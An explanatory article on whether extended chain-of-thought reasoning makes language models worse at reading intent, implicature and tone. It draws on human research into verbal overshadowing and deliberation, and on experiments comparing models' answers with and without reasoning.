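# Does extended thinking make language models worse at tone, tact and reading intent?

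## What does it mean to ask whether thinking harms a model's social skill?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to reason at length in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought, and a model trained to produce a long one by default is called a reasoning model. The practice improves results on mathematics and code, but its effect on the social side of conversation (working out what somebody means, noticing that they are upset, answering in a fitting tone) is much less clear. There is some reason to suspect harm, because psychologists have found that explicit reasoning makes people worse at certain things they otherwise do well.

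To illustrate the worry, suppose a programmer types to an assistant, "some of the tests failed, it's been a long week". One possible reply is "Ugh, sorry. Want to paste the failures here, or leave it till Monday?" Another points out that "some" doesn't specify a number and could include every test, asks for the exact count, lists likely causes under headings, and ends with a bullet point on managing fatigue. Nothing in the longer reply is false, and the list of causes might help. Most people would still feel that it had gone wrong, and it goes wrong in several ways.

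The assistant took the words too literally. A person who writes "some of the tests failed" almost certainly means that the others passed. It also handled the programmer badly. Someone who writes "It's been a long week" is saying they are tired, and may also be asking for help, a little sympathy or permission to stop. The tone was wrong too, because the assistant answered one lower-case line with an incident report. Tact would matter if the programmer's own careless change on Thursday had caused the failures, because the assistant would have to mention that and could do so more or less kindly.

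A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. The reply "I infer that a subset of the tests failed and that you are fatigued" gets the meaning and the feeling right but the style badly wrong. "oh no, ALL of them?? you poor thing" has roughly the right style but misreads the sentence. So thinking might worsen one skill and leave another unchanged, or even improve it.

### The vocabulary

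Pragmatics is the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means from what is literally said. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example "Could you pass me the salt, please?", which listeners hear as a request even though it is worded as a question about ability. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, lists the earlier conversation, shared knowledge, politeness and irony among the things listeners draw on. A model that is bad at this tends to take words literally or misjudge the speaker's intention.

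An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how thinking changes the way models read everyday words, gives the example of someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", implying no.

A scalar implicature is an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. For example, someone who reads "some of the tests failed" infers that not all of them did, reasoning that a programmer who knew that every test had failed would have written "all". This inference is not part of the literal meaning, since "some of the tests failed, in fact all of them did" is not a contradiction. In logic, "some" means "at least one", so the pedantic reply to the programmer was logically correct but a poor guess at what the programmer meant.

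Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, feel and intend. It allows someone to recognize, for example, that a colleague who has not seen last night's test results still believes the release will go ahead. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats this ability as central to social reasoning and reports that models that pass standard tests of it often fail when the wording changes slightly.

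Nobody has settled whether language models use separate computations for pragmatics and theory of mind or substantially shared ones, two possibilities described in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026). If the computations are substantially shared, harm to one ability should usually appear in the other. Otherwise, thinking could easily make a model worse at pragmatics while making it better at tracking who knows what.

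Register is the level of formality and the style of language that suit a situation. "Which ones?" suits a message to a friend, and "please specify the affected tests" suits a form. Tact is saying what needs saying in a way that respects the other person's feelings and standing. "The failures start with Thursday's change, and it looks like a one-line fix" is tactful, while "you broke the build" gives much the same information tactlessly. Character is a model's stable dispositions in how it treats people, judges situations and speaks. Unlike tact, which can show in a single reply, character shows only over many, as when a model is as patient with the tenth muddled question as with the first.

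### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and repeats the computation to get the next. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The model generates a chain of thought in the same way before it writes the final answer, so every token of the answer depends on the chain of thought as well as on the user's message.

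This suggests one way thinking could affect tone. The programmer's message is ten words long, while OpenAI says the reasoning for a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. By the time the model begins its reply, most of the text it is continuing may be its own analysis. We need experiments to tell whether this makes the reply more analytical in style.

The oldest way to get a chain of thought is to add "think step by step" to the prompt, which leads an ordinary chat model, with no special training, to write its working into the reply. A reasoning model has been trained to produce a chain of thought. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes the dominant training method. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of reasoning. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which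 the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. In the resulting trace, which is the text of the reasoning for one answer, the model tends to define the problem, break it into parts, go back over the parts to correct them, and then decide.

The choice of training problems matters for social skill. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a family of openly released models. For the first reasoning stage, the team gathered problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that came with verified answers or test cases. They removed any that a program could not easily verify, including requests for general text. The reinforcement learning that followed used 3,995 problems, each with an automatic checker. It would be hard to write such a checker for a kind reply to a tired programmer. The models therefore learned to think at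 length on tasks with one right answer, although a later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and used a model of human preferences to reward some replies.

Results about "think step by step" prompts do not automatically apply to reasoning models. The prompt changes only what an ordinary model writes on that occasion, whereas reasoning training changes the model's weights, which may also change how it writes when it is not thinking.

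### Turning thinking up and down

Many reasoning models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. When thinking is off in Qwen3, the software places an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn, and the model goes straight to its answer. This setting allows a same-weights comparison, which tests the same model with more and less thinking. The Qwen3 report includes some of these comparisons for its largest model. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 40.1 without thinking and 85.7 with it. On Arena-Hard, which the team used to measure human preferences on general topics, it scored 96.1 without thinking and 95.6 with it. Thinking could not have raised the Arena-Hard score much, because it was already near the maximum, but it could have lowered it a lot, and the score barely changed.

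Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking. The Qwen team used slightly different sampling settings in the two modes. A bigger problem is that when the team taught the model to work in both modes, the thinking examples reused the earlier problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, while the non-thinking examples included creative writing and role-play. The non-thinking mode therefore had more practice at conversation, even though both modes use the same weights.

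A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model may spend on reasoning. For Qwen3, the software counts tokens, stops the trace at the limit and inserts a sentence saying that the user's time is short and the model must now answer. Kou and colleagues noticed that this sentence might itself influence the answer, so they also ran their tests with only a closing marker in its place. Writing a budget into the prompt is much less effective. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers told DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, to stay within budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and it produced about 8,000 regardless of the budget.

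Some models always think before answering. Researchers can still force the thinking block to be empty, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does by inserting one line that declares the thinking finished, but these models were never trained on empty blocks. Even in a model that lets users turn thinking off, "no thinking" can mean two things. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models on images and video, compared the official "off" setting with the thinking prompt plus an empty thought. For several models, among them Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, the empty thought scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower, although neither condition contained any thinking. An experiment that used the empty thought as its baseline could mistake that gap for a benefit of thinking.

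The large commercial models have mostly moved from token budgets to effort levels. On older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, developers set a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as a target rather than a strict cap. Google announced named thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models in November 2025 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels, from low to max, and calls them soft guidance. No level guarantees a thinking trace, and an easy question may get none. A short, chatty message such as the programmer's might therefore get no thinking at two different settings, and a study that compared those settings would be comparing replies that were all written without thinking.

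Increasingly, developers also can't turn thinking off in the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 accepted an effort level of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer tries to disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and Google's *Thinking* describes no way to turn it off on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outsiders can compare a lot of thinking with a little on these models, but they can't test the models without thinking. If the first few hundred tokens of thinking cause the harm, that comparison won't show it. OpenAI also hides the raw trace. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open models, which are smaller and usually somewhat less capable.

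### Three claims that sound like one

"Thinking makes models worse with people" can mean that thinking harms the skill itself. Suppose a manager asks "can we ship tonight?" and the programmer answers "some of the tests failed". The programmer means no, and a model that calls the answer unclear has misread it. If a model gets such cases right with thinking off and wrong with thinking on, thinking has harmed the skill. To show this, researchers need to test the same weights with thinking on and off, using cases on which competent people agree. Tact can't be scored against an answer key, so testing it requires human judges who don't know which replies were written with thinking.

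A weaker claim is that thinking changes which acceptable reading or style the model chooses. With no manager and no question about shipping, "some of the tests failed" allows both the everyday reading and the logical one. Kou and colleagues built their study around this. They ran each item several times and recorded *r*, the share of definite answers that took the everyday reading. Averaging *r* over all items gives a rate *R*, and the effect of thinking is the difference between two such rates:

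Δ*R* = *R*(thinking) − *R*(off)

If a model takes the everyday reading 60% of the time without thinking and 40% with it, Δ*R* is −20 percentage points. Of the 40 open models tested, 30 became reliably more literal about "some" or "or". An ordinary accuracy score would count that shift as a loss if the answer key used the everyday reading, "not all", and as a gain if it used the logical one. A changed rate alone doesn't show harm, because an auditor may well want the logical reading that the tired programmer doesn't. To call the change a harm, a researcher also needs evidence of what speakers in that situation meant, or which style they would have preferred.

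The broadest claim is that reasoning models as a class are less pleasant to talk to than ordinary chat models. A user who tries a new model and finds it cold probably has this claim in mind. Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off cannot settle it. Training on checkable problems might make a model's tone flatter whether or not it is thinking, and the comparison would then find no effect. Kou and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo-3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training. Late in reinforcement learning, the model came to read "some" more literally even without thinking, and the additional effect of thinking shrank almost to nothing.

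Thinking might make every reasoning model slightly less tactful, and the newest of them could still be more tactful than any older chat model because they are better models overall. Evidence for a claim about reasoning models as a class has to come from many models, ideally in pairs that share a starting point and differ only in whether they had reasoning training. One or two models are not enough, because they may be exceptions. When Kou and colleagues switched thinking on in DeepSeek-V4, it moved towards the everyday reading of "some", while most of the other models moved away from it.

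## When does deliberation make people worse, and does it harm their social skills?

Deliberation usually helps people. Psychologists often use this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but "ten cents" comes to mind at once. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, cite evidence that people who deliberate longer do better on questions like this, where their first answer is wrong.

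The suspicion that extended thinking harms language models' social skills comes from a smaller group of experiments, in which people did worse after putting their thoughts into words. The best-known of these used faces, jam and strings of letters. Whether the results apply to social skills depends on why putting thoughts into words hurt performance, and whether it can also hurt people's understanding of others.

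### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Half of the viewers then described the robber in writing while the rest did an unrelated writing task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a photo lineup. Those who had described him succeeded about 25 percentage points less often. Describing something in words can impair later recognition of it, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

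Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which all preregistered their plans and followed the same protocol, developed with Schooler's help. Participants watched the 44-second video, then spent five minutes either describing the robber's face in as much detail as they could or listing countries and their capitals. After 20 minutes on a crossword, they chose one of eight faces or answered "not present". Those who had described the face picked out the robber 4 percentage points less often than the others (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In the 1990 experiment with this order of tasks, the difference was 22 points.

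The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. One laboratory noticed that the protocol had reversed the sequence of the experiment it was meant to copy, where people did the filler task first and wrote their description just before the lineup. Twenty-two of the laboratories reran the study in the intended order. Every one found a loss, and the overall loss was 16 points (12 to 20), compared with 25 in the original experiment. So the effect is real and fairly large when the lineup comes straight after the description, though only about two-thirds of its original size, and it nearly vanishes when 20 minutes separate them. Swapping the tasks also changed how long people waited before they described the robber, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two delays matters.

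It is also unclear whether the describers' memory had got worse. When they failed to pick the robber, they were more likely than the others to answer "not present" and less likely to pick an innocent man. *On the Applied Implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, a reply to the replication, raises the possibility that they remembered the face as well as anyone but had become more cautious. An earlier experiment by Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) supports this. Describers did better when the robber was missing from the lineup, because they more often declined to choose, and describing did no harm when people had to choose somebody. Other researchers have found harm even when people had to choose, so caution is unlikely to explain everything. Models that read "some" literally present a similar difficulty, because a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean a lost skill.

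### Why words can get in the way

One explanation is that people confuse their description with their memory. Someone who writes "brown hair, thin face, about thirty" may later compare the faces in a lineup with that crude description instead of with what they saw. On this view, describing should do most harm to people who can perceive more than they can say. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews a wine experiment that is consistent with this. People tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to identify it among other wines. Describing harmed only the people who drank wine but had no training in it. Trained tasters had the vocabulary for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had noticed little that their words could distort.

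Those people had not been assigned to be experts or beginners, so some other difference between them might explain the result. The same researchers later trained people to recognise mushrooms. Describing a mushroom made recognition worse for people who had learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye, and tended to improve it for those who had learned facts and concepts about them.

An inaccurate description can't be the whole explanation, however. When people saw two faces and described one of them, they became worse at recognising both. In another experiment, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face. The quality of a description is also often unrelated to how well its writer then does, which is hard to explain if errors in the description cause the harm. Schooler therefore proposed in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) that describing changes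 how people look at things. We recognise a face largely as a whole, but we describe it by naming its parts, and someone who has just been listing noses and eyebrows may keep looking at parts.

Macrae and Lewis (2001) tested something similar without asking people to describe the robber. They showed people the 1990 robbery video and then a series of large letters made up of small ones, such as a big S built from little js. Compared with a control group who read a text, people who had to name the small letters were worse at identifying the robber, and people who named the large letters were better. If describing works in the same way, its effect should also wear off. A delay does remove much of the harm, and so does listening to music or working on a maze before the lineup.

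The original memory seems to survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, point to one of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to recognise the picture reduced the impairment. They interpret this to mean that people reach the accurate visual memory before the verbal version, so a quick answer escapes the interference. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the usual effect in 70 people with ordinary mental imagery and no effect in 61 people without any. This fits the idea that the words compete with a mental picture, but doesn't prove it.

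All these explanations rest on weaker evidence than the effect itself. Daniel Simons, who edited the replication report, concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Insights Into Eyewitness Memory From Groundbreaking Replication Initiative* that most earlier studies of verbal overshadowing had tested too few people to detect it reliably. Many of the experiments on its causes come from the same period. Chin and Schooler wrote that surprisingly few researchers had tried to measure the supposed change in processing directly. They also expected the causes to differ between situations.

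The explanations all attribute the impairment to a mismatch: a task goes best with one kind of mental representation or processing, and putting thoughts into words brings in another. There is little mismatch when the material is easy to put into words. Liu and colleagues note that Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found no such impairment for a spoken statement.

### Reasons, rules and choices

A related harm comes from paying attention to the wrong things. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts than students who just tasted and rated. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students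 who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler suggested that asking people for reasons draws their attention to poor criteria. A taster who has to say something about a jam might mention the lumps because they are easy to name, then rate the jam lower even though the lumps hadn't spoiled the taste. Working through every attribute instead makes the options look more alike, because nearly every option turns out to have good and bad points.

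Disagreeing with experts about which jam tastes best may not mean that someone has chosen badly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged a similar objection, that opinions formed after reflection might be better informed and less impulsive, so they tested whether people stayed happy with what they had chosen. Students picked a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it some weeks later. Their lower satisfaction is better evidence of harm than disagreement with a panel of tasters, because the students were judging by their own standard.

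Arthur Reber studied how people learn artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of letters. In a grammar simpler than those used in real experiments, a string might have to start with T or P, continue with any number of Ss and end in X or V. TSSX would follow the rules and TXSS would break them. People who have studied enough examples can tell new strings that follow the rules from strings that don't, but they can't say how. In a 1976 study, Reber found that people did worse when he told them to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues, who survey this literature, add that only some of the later studies found the same.

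They also describe experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories while explaining to themselves why each item belonged where it did. Explaining helps people find broad, simple patterns, but when the pattern had exceptions, the explainers learned more slowly and made more mistakes, presumably because they kept trying to apply a neat rule. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found a similar effect in problem solving. Thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the answer tends to arrive all at once, but not at problems that can be solved step by step.

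The general claim that people should leave complicated choices to intuition has little support. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) reported that people making a complicated choice, such as between four cars with a dozen attributes each, chose better if a puzzle distracted them for a few minutes than if they spent the time thinking. They credited this to "unconscious thought", and the idea became a popular reason to sleep on big decisions. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for the distracted group. When they pooled the earlier studies, they found that the apparent advantage came from small, unreliable ones. Evidence still supports the narrower claim that deliberation can do harm when the material is hard to put into words, or when giving reasons draws attention to features that are easy to name but don't matter much.

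Social skill doesn't fall clearly on either side of this line. A friend's face is hard to describe in words, but a message like "It's been a long week" is already in words, and a reader can easily say what it suggests about the writer. Even with text, though, it's often hard to say why a reply sounds cold, and someone checking it for politeness may count the pleases and thank-yous and miss the tone.

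### Reading what others feel

Many people believe that understanding others depends on intuition. In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?* (2016), Ma-Kellams and Lerner asked 100 people how they would coach an employee to get better at inferring what others feel. Seventy-four recommended thinking intuitively, and 26 recommended thinking analytically. When the aim was to make the employee worse at it, 84 out of 106 recommended thinking analytically.

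There is a respectable case for this belief. The psychologist Nalini Ambady studied "thin slices", very short samples of behaviour. In Ambady and Rosenthal's *Half a Minute* (1993), strangers watched silent clips of college teachers, each under 30 seconds long, and rated how the teachers came across. Their pooled ratings predicted the evaluations the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Ambady later cut the clips to five seconds and then to two. According to Harvard Magazine's *Snap Judgments Work* (2001), the ratings still predicted the evaluations, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

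This result shows that quick judgements can be good, but not that slower ones would be worse. Student evaluations are impressions too, so they don't measure exactly what a teacher is like. A likeable manner may raise both a stranger's rating and a student's evaluation.

Ambady made the stronger claim in *The Perils of Pondering* (2010), which argues that thin-slice judgements are intuitive and that deliberating makes them less accurate. Some of the evidence comes from *On Being Sad and Mistaken* (2002), which Ambady wrote with Heather Gray. Sad participants were less accurate than others at judging teachers from brief clips and at judging what relationship two people had. Ambady and Gray suspected that sadness makes people deliberate more, so they gave some sad participants a distracting task to do while they judged, which would leave less room for deliberation. Those participants became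 more accurate, even though a second task normally makes people worse at the first. This is still indirect evidence about deliberation, because sadness has many other effects and the task may have helped by taking people's minds off their mood.

Quick impressions also have faults. In *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*, Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues (2025) asked people to report their thoughts as they rated lessons. Those who saw 30 seconds of a lesson relied mainly on fast, associative thinking, and their impressions tended to be negative and hardly changed once formed. Those who watched ten minutes also used slower, more analytical thinking, which sometimes revised the first impression. The study was exploratory and did not set out to show which group was right, but if a first impression is unfair, not revising it is a drawback.

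Ma-Kellams and Lerner found evidence against the popular belief. In one study, 72 senior professionals on courses at Harvard paired off for a three-minute mock job interview, then rated how strongly they had felt 20 emotions and how strongly they thought their partner had. The study measured empathic accuracy, which is how well someone infers another person's feelings, by how close these guesses came to the partner's own ratings. Participants also took a short test made up of the bat-and-ball puzzle and two others with tempting wrong answers. People who resisted the tempting answers read their partners somewhat better (a standardised effect of 0.24, p = .042).

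In a larger study, 449 professionals looked at photographs that showed only a person's eyes and chose which of four words best described each person's state of mind. Those who solved all three puzzles got an average of 26.4 out of 36 right, compared with 24.9 for those who solved none. The relation remained after Ma-Kellams and Lerner controlled for intelligence. But the difference is only one and a half photographs, and the test's answer key records what other observers agreed on, since nobody knows what the people in the pictures were really feeling.

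In both studies, the careful thinkers might have differed from the others in some other way, such as how hard they tried. To test whether careful thought itself helps, Ma-Kellams and Lerner ran an experiment with 74 professionals. They asked half to write for three minutes about a time when careful reasoning had served them well, and half about a time when intuition had. Everyone then did the mock interview. The reasoning group's guesses had an average correlation of 0.76 with their partners' ratings, compared with 0.66 for the intuition group (p = .048).

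This is the most direct of the three experiments, but it is fragile. The p-value means that if the two kinds of writing had the same effect, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in twenty. No group wrote about something neutral, so remembering careful reasoning may have made people more accurate, or remembering a successful hunch may have made them overconfident and less accurate. Also, nobody deliberated at length about their partner. The writing was meant to put people in a certain frame of mind, which differs from analysing a particular person's feelings step by step.

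Both sets of results may well be true. Viewers of a silent two-second clip have only posture, movement and expression to go on, so they have little to reason about. In an interview, people also hear what their partner says and can think about what it would be like to say it. Ma-Kellams and Lerner mention other research in which thinking more carefully mostly made no difference to how well people recognised basic emotions in photographs of faces. They also cite Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), who argue that neither intuition nor deliberation is more accurate in general, and that accuracy depends on whether the rule someone uses suits the situation. The human evidence on reading feelings is therefore mixed, and it gives no good reason to expect that thinking will generally make people worse at it.

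### Deciding how to treat others

Social skill includes deciding how to behave as well as understanding other people. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think. In their experiments, each member of a group of four received a small sum and decided how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and split it equally. The group does best if everybody gives everything, but each player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

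Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories. When they counted only the people who had kept to the time limits, as the original analysis did, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more of their money than the other group. But this excluded about two-thirds of the hurried group, for missing the ten-second limit, and hardly anyone in the other group, for answering too early. If people who decide slowly also tend to give less, perhaps because they are confused or suspicious, excluding them makes the hurried group look more generous even if the time limit had no effect.

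When the researchers included everybody, the difference disappeared. The hurried group gave 0.4 points less than the others, whereas in the original experiment, computed the same way, it gave 8.6 points more. The replication removes the best-known reason for believing that reflection makes people selfish, though it doesn't rule out an effect on generosity in other settings, especially since so many people ignored the deadline. A game about money is also a poor guide to tact, because giving more to a common pot doesn't require anyone to find the right words for a colleague who has made an embarrassing mistake.

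### Reading "some" in a hurry

The human evidence on scalar implicature is more consistent, and it suggests that deliberation does no harm. The main experiments ask people to judge sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" as true or false. Because all elephants are mammals, people who take "some" literally call the sentence true, while those who make the usual inference that "some" means "not all" call it false.

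Two well-known accounts describe how people reach the everyday reading of "some" as "not all". On the effort account, which draws on the work of Sperber and Wilson, listeners start with the literal meaning and have to work to get to "not all", so those with little time or attention may stop at the literal meaning. On the default-and-cancel account, which comes from Levinson, "not all" comes to mind automatically, and listeners drop it if the context or a check of the literal meaning gives them reason to. On this account, extra thought should make people more literal, at least if they use it to check what the words strictly mean.

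Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, compared the two accounts by timing people's answers. People who rejected sentences like the one about elephants took longer to answer than people who accepted them. When the researchers then limited the response time, people accepted these sentences as true 72% of the time with 0.9 seconds and 56% with three seconds. The extra time made people less literal, as the effort account predicts.

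De Neys and Schaeken (2007) had participants remember a pattern of dots while they judged the sentences, which took up some of their attention but did not limit their time. Participants rejected fewer of the sentences when the pattern was harder to remember, so they too became more literal. Noveck had earlier found that children accept such sentences more often than adults do. This is hard to explain if the everyday reading comes first automatically and the literal reading takes extra work. However, children may differ from adults in other ways, such as how strictly they judge a sentence that is true but odd.

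One weakness of these experiments is that nobody who knew about elephants would say "Some elephants are mammals" in conversation, and a reader has to recall a fact about zoology as well as interpret "some". Grodner and colleagues (2010) used a more natural task. Participants looked at a display of characters and heard an instruction to pick the one who had "some of" a set of objects, while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked towards the character who had only part of the set about as quickly as they found the right character when the instruction contained "all", so inferring "not all" seemed to take no extra time.

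Degen and Tanenhaus (2015) explained the disagreement by proposing that how fast people reach the everyday reading depends on how natural "some" sounds in the context and which other words the speaker might have used. If they are right, the effort account is too simple, because a helpful context can make the inference almost immediate. That still doesn't support the idea that thinking makes people literal. Grodner and colleagues showed that people can quickly infer "not all", and did not find that people dropped the inference when they had more time.

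An important gap in this evidence is that participants had only a few seconds to think, and none of them wrote out an analysis of the word "some" before answering, as a reasoning model may do. A person who did so might well fall back on the logical meaning and abandon their first reading. But on the timescale of ordinary conversation, a rushed or distracted colleague is the most likely to wonder whether "some of the tests failed" includes all of them. From the human experiments, we would therefore expect a model given more time to think to take the programmer less literally. Kou and colleagues found the opposite in most of the open models they tested.

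## Do models get worse where thinking makes people worse?

Sometimes they do. Liu and colleagues tested language models with and without a chain of thought on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that deliberation makes people worse. The models did clearly worse with a chain of thought on three of the six. On the other three, it helped some models, hurt others or made no difference. None of the six is a social task. The closest is recognising a face, which involves a person but no conversation.

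The models date from 2024 and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For nearly all of them, "thinking" meant that the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so the same weights produced both kinds of answer. On the three tasks where thinking did harm, the researchers also cut off direct answers after 10 tokens, which left no room to reason. Without that limit, some direct answers might have included reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time. An experiment that allows this partly compares thinking with thinking, so it may miss both benefits and harms.

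### Strings of letters

The first task used 100 artificial grammars, much like the ones Reber's participants learned. A model saw 15 strings that followed a grammar, then had to say whether a new string followed it too. Half of the new strings did, and the other half were correct strings with one letter changed. Each grammar had 44 new strings, for a total of 4,400 problems, and guessing would get half of them right.

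GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. In one failure, the examples included DGBDC, FDXDC and DGUMQQR, and the new string was DGBDQC. GPT-4o wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected DGBDQC because it had only six. The string was correct, and GPT-4o had invented the seven-letter rule, since nine of the 15 examples have fewer than seven letters.

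This looks like the human failure, in which people do worse because they search for explicit rules. GPT-4o may also have done worse because its reasoning relied on a letter count that it got wrong. Models are bad at counting letters because they read tokens instead of single letters.

Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Llama 3.1 model scored between 6 and 9 percentage points lower with reasoning. Three other Llama models dropped only about two points, but their scores had little room to fall because they were between 54% and 61% without reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning.

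The largest gap is between o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and GPT-4o answering directly. On a subset of 440 problems, o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o scored 94.0%, a gap of 36.3 points. This compares two different models because the researchers could not turn off o1-preview's thinking. But on a subset of the same size, GPT-4o's own score fell from 94.0% when it answered directly to 62.5% with a chain of thought, so thinking alone can account for most of the gap.

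Better instructions helped only a little. GPT-4o's accuracy with reasoning rose to 68.4% when it was told to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible way to learn these grammars. Later work suggests the problem also occurs in other tasks. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that direct answers beat chain of thought when models have to infer a pattern from examples, and that reasoning models did no better than ordinary models answering directly, despite using 40 times as many tokens. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested rule-finding in four specially designed games. It attributes the harm to badly structured reasoning and describes ways of structuring it that improved accuracy.

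### Faces and vehicles

In the face task, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in each problem fitted the same short description, such as a young woman with long, curly brown hair and green eyes, so such a description could not identify the right one. All six models scored lower when they reasoned first, although for one the difference could easily be chance.

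This may not be verbal overshadowing, because one follow-up result doesn't fit. The researchers also gave GPT-4o faces that differed in features such as hair and age. If it were verbal overshadowing, the harm should have shrunk, because words should have been enough to tell these faces apart. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a bigger drop than before. The models could also see the original picture throughout, whereas the witnesses in the human experiments had to remember the robber.

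The third task tested how models learn categories that have exceptions. A model read descriptions of ten vehicles one at a time, guessed whether each was in class A or B, and was then told the right answer. One feature, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles", suggested a rule about cold and warm climates that worked for about eight of the ten vehicles. The license plate identified every vehicle exactly. The model went through the list until it got all ten right, up to a limit of 15 times, and could still see its earlier guesses and the right answers.

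GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned, an increase of 331%. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten right, the same score as following the climate rule and ignoring the exceptions.

| Model | Strings classified correctly (direct → reasoning) | Faces matched correctly (direct → reasoning) | Passes needed to learn the vehicles (direct → reasoning) |
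|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

A more specific prompt removed the harm in the vehicle task. When told to focus on the license plate and check whether it had seen the same one before, GPT-4o learned the whole list by the second pass, with or without reasoning. So it could reason its way to the right answers, but without that instruction it reasoned about the wrong feature. Wilson and Schooler suspected that their jam tasters had made much the same mistake.

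### Where the harm did not carry over

People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of the form "if A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B", mixed with consistent pairs. Reasoning often helped a great deal. On one set of pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2%, barely better than guessing, to 93.9%. The researchers point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while the models' training data contained plenty of it. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did fairly well without reasoning, lost four to eight points with it on the two larger sets.

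In the spatial task, models saw two cups of different sizes, one containing water. They had to choose how full the other should be for the water to reach both rims at the same tilt. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. The five models scored between 35% and 42% without reasoning and between 31% and 40% with it, and none of the differences was reliable. The researchers suggest that models have no experience of moving cups, so they have no physical intuition that reasoning in words could disrupt.

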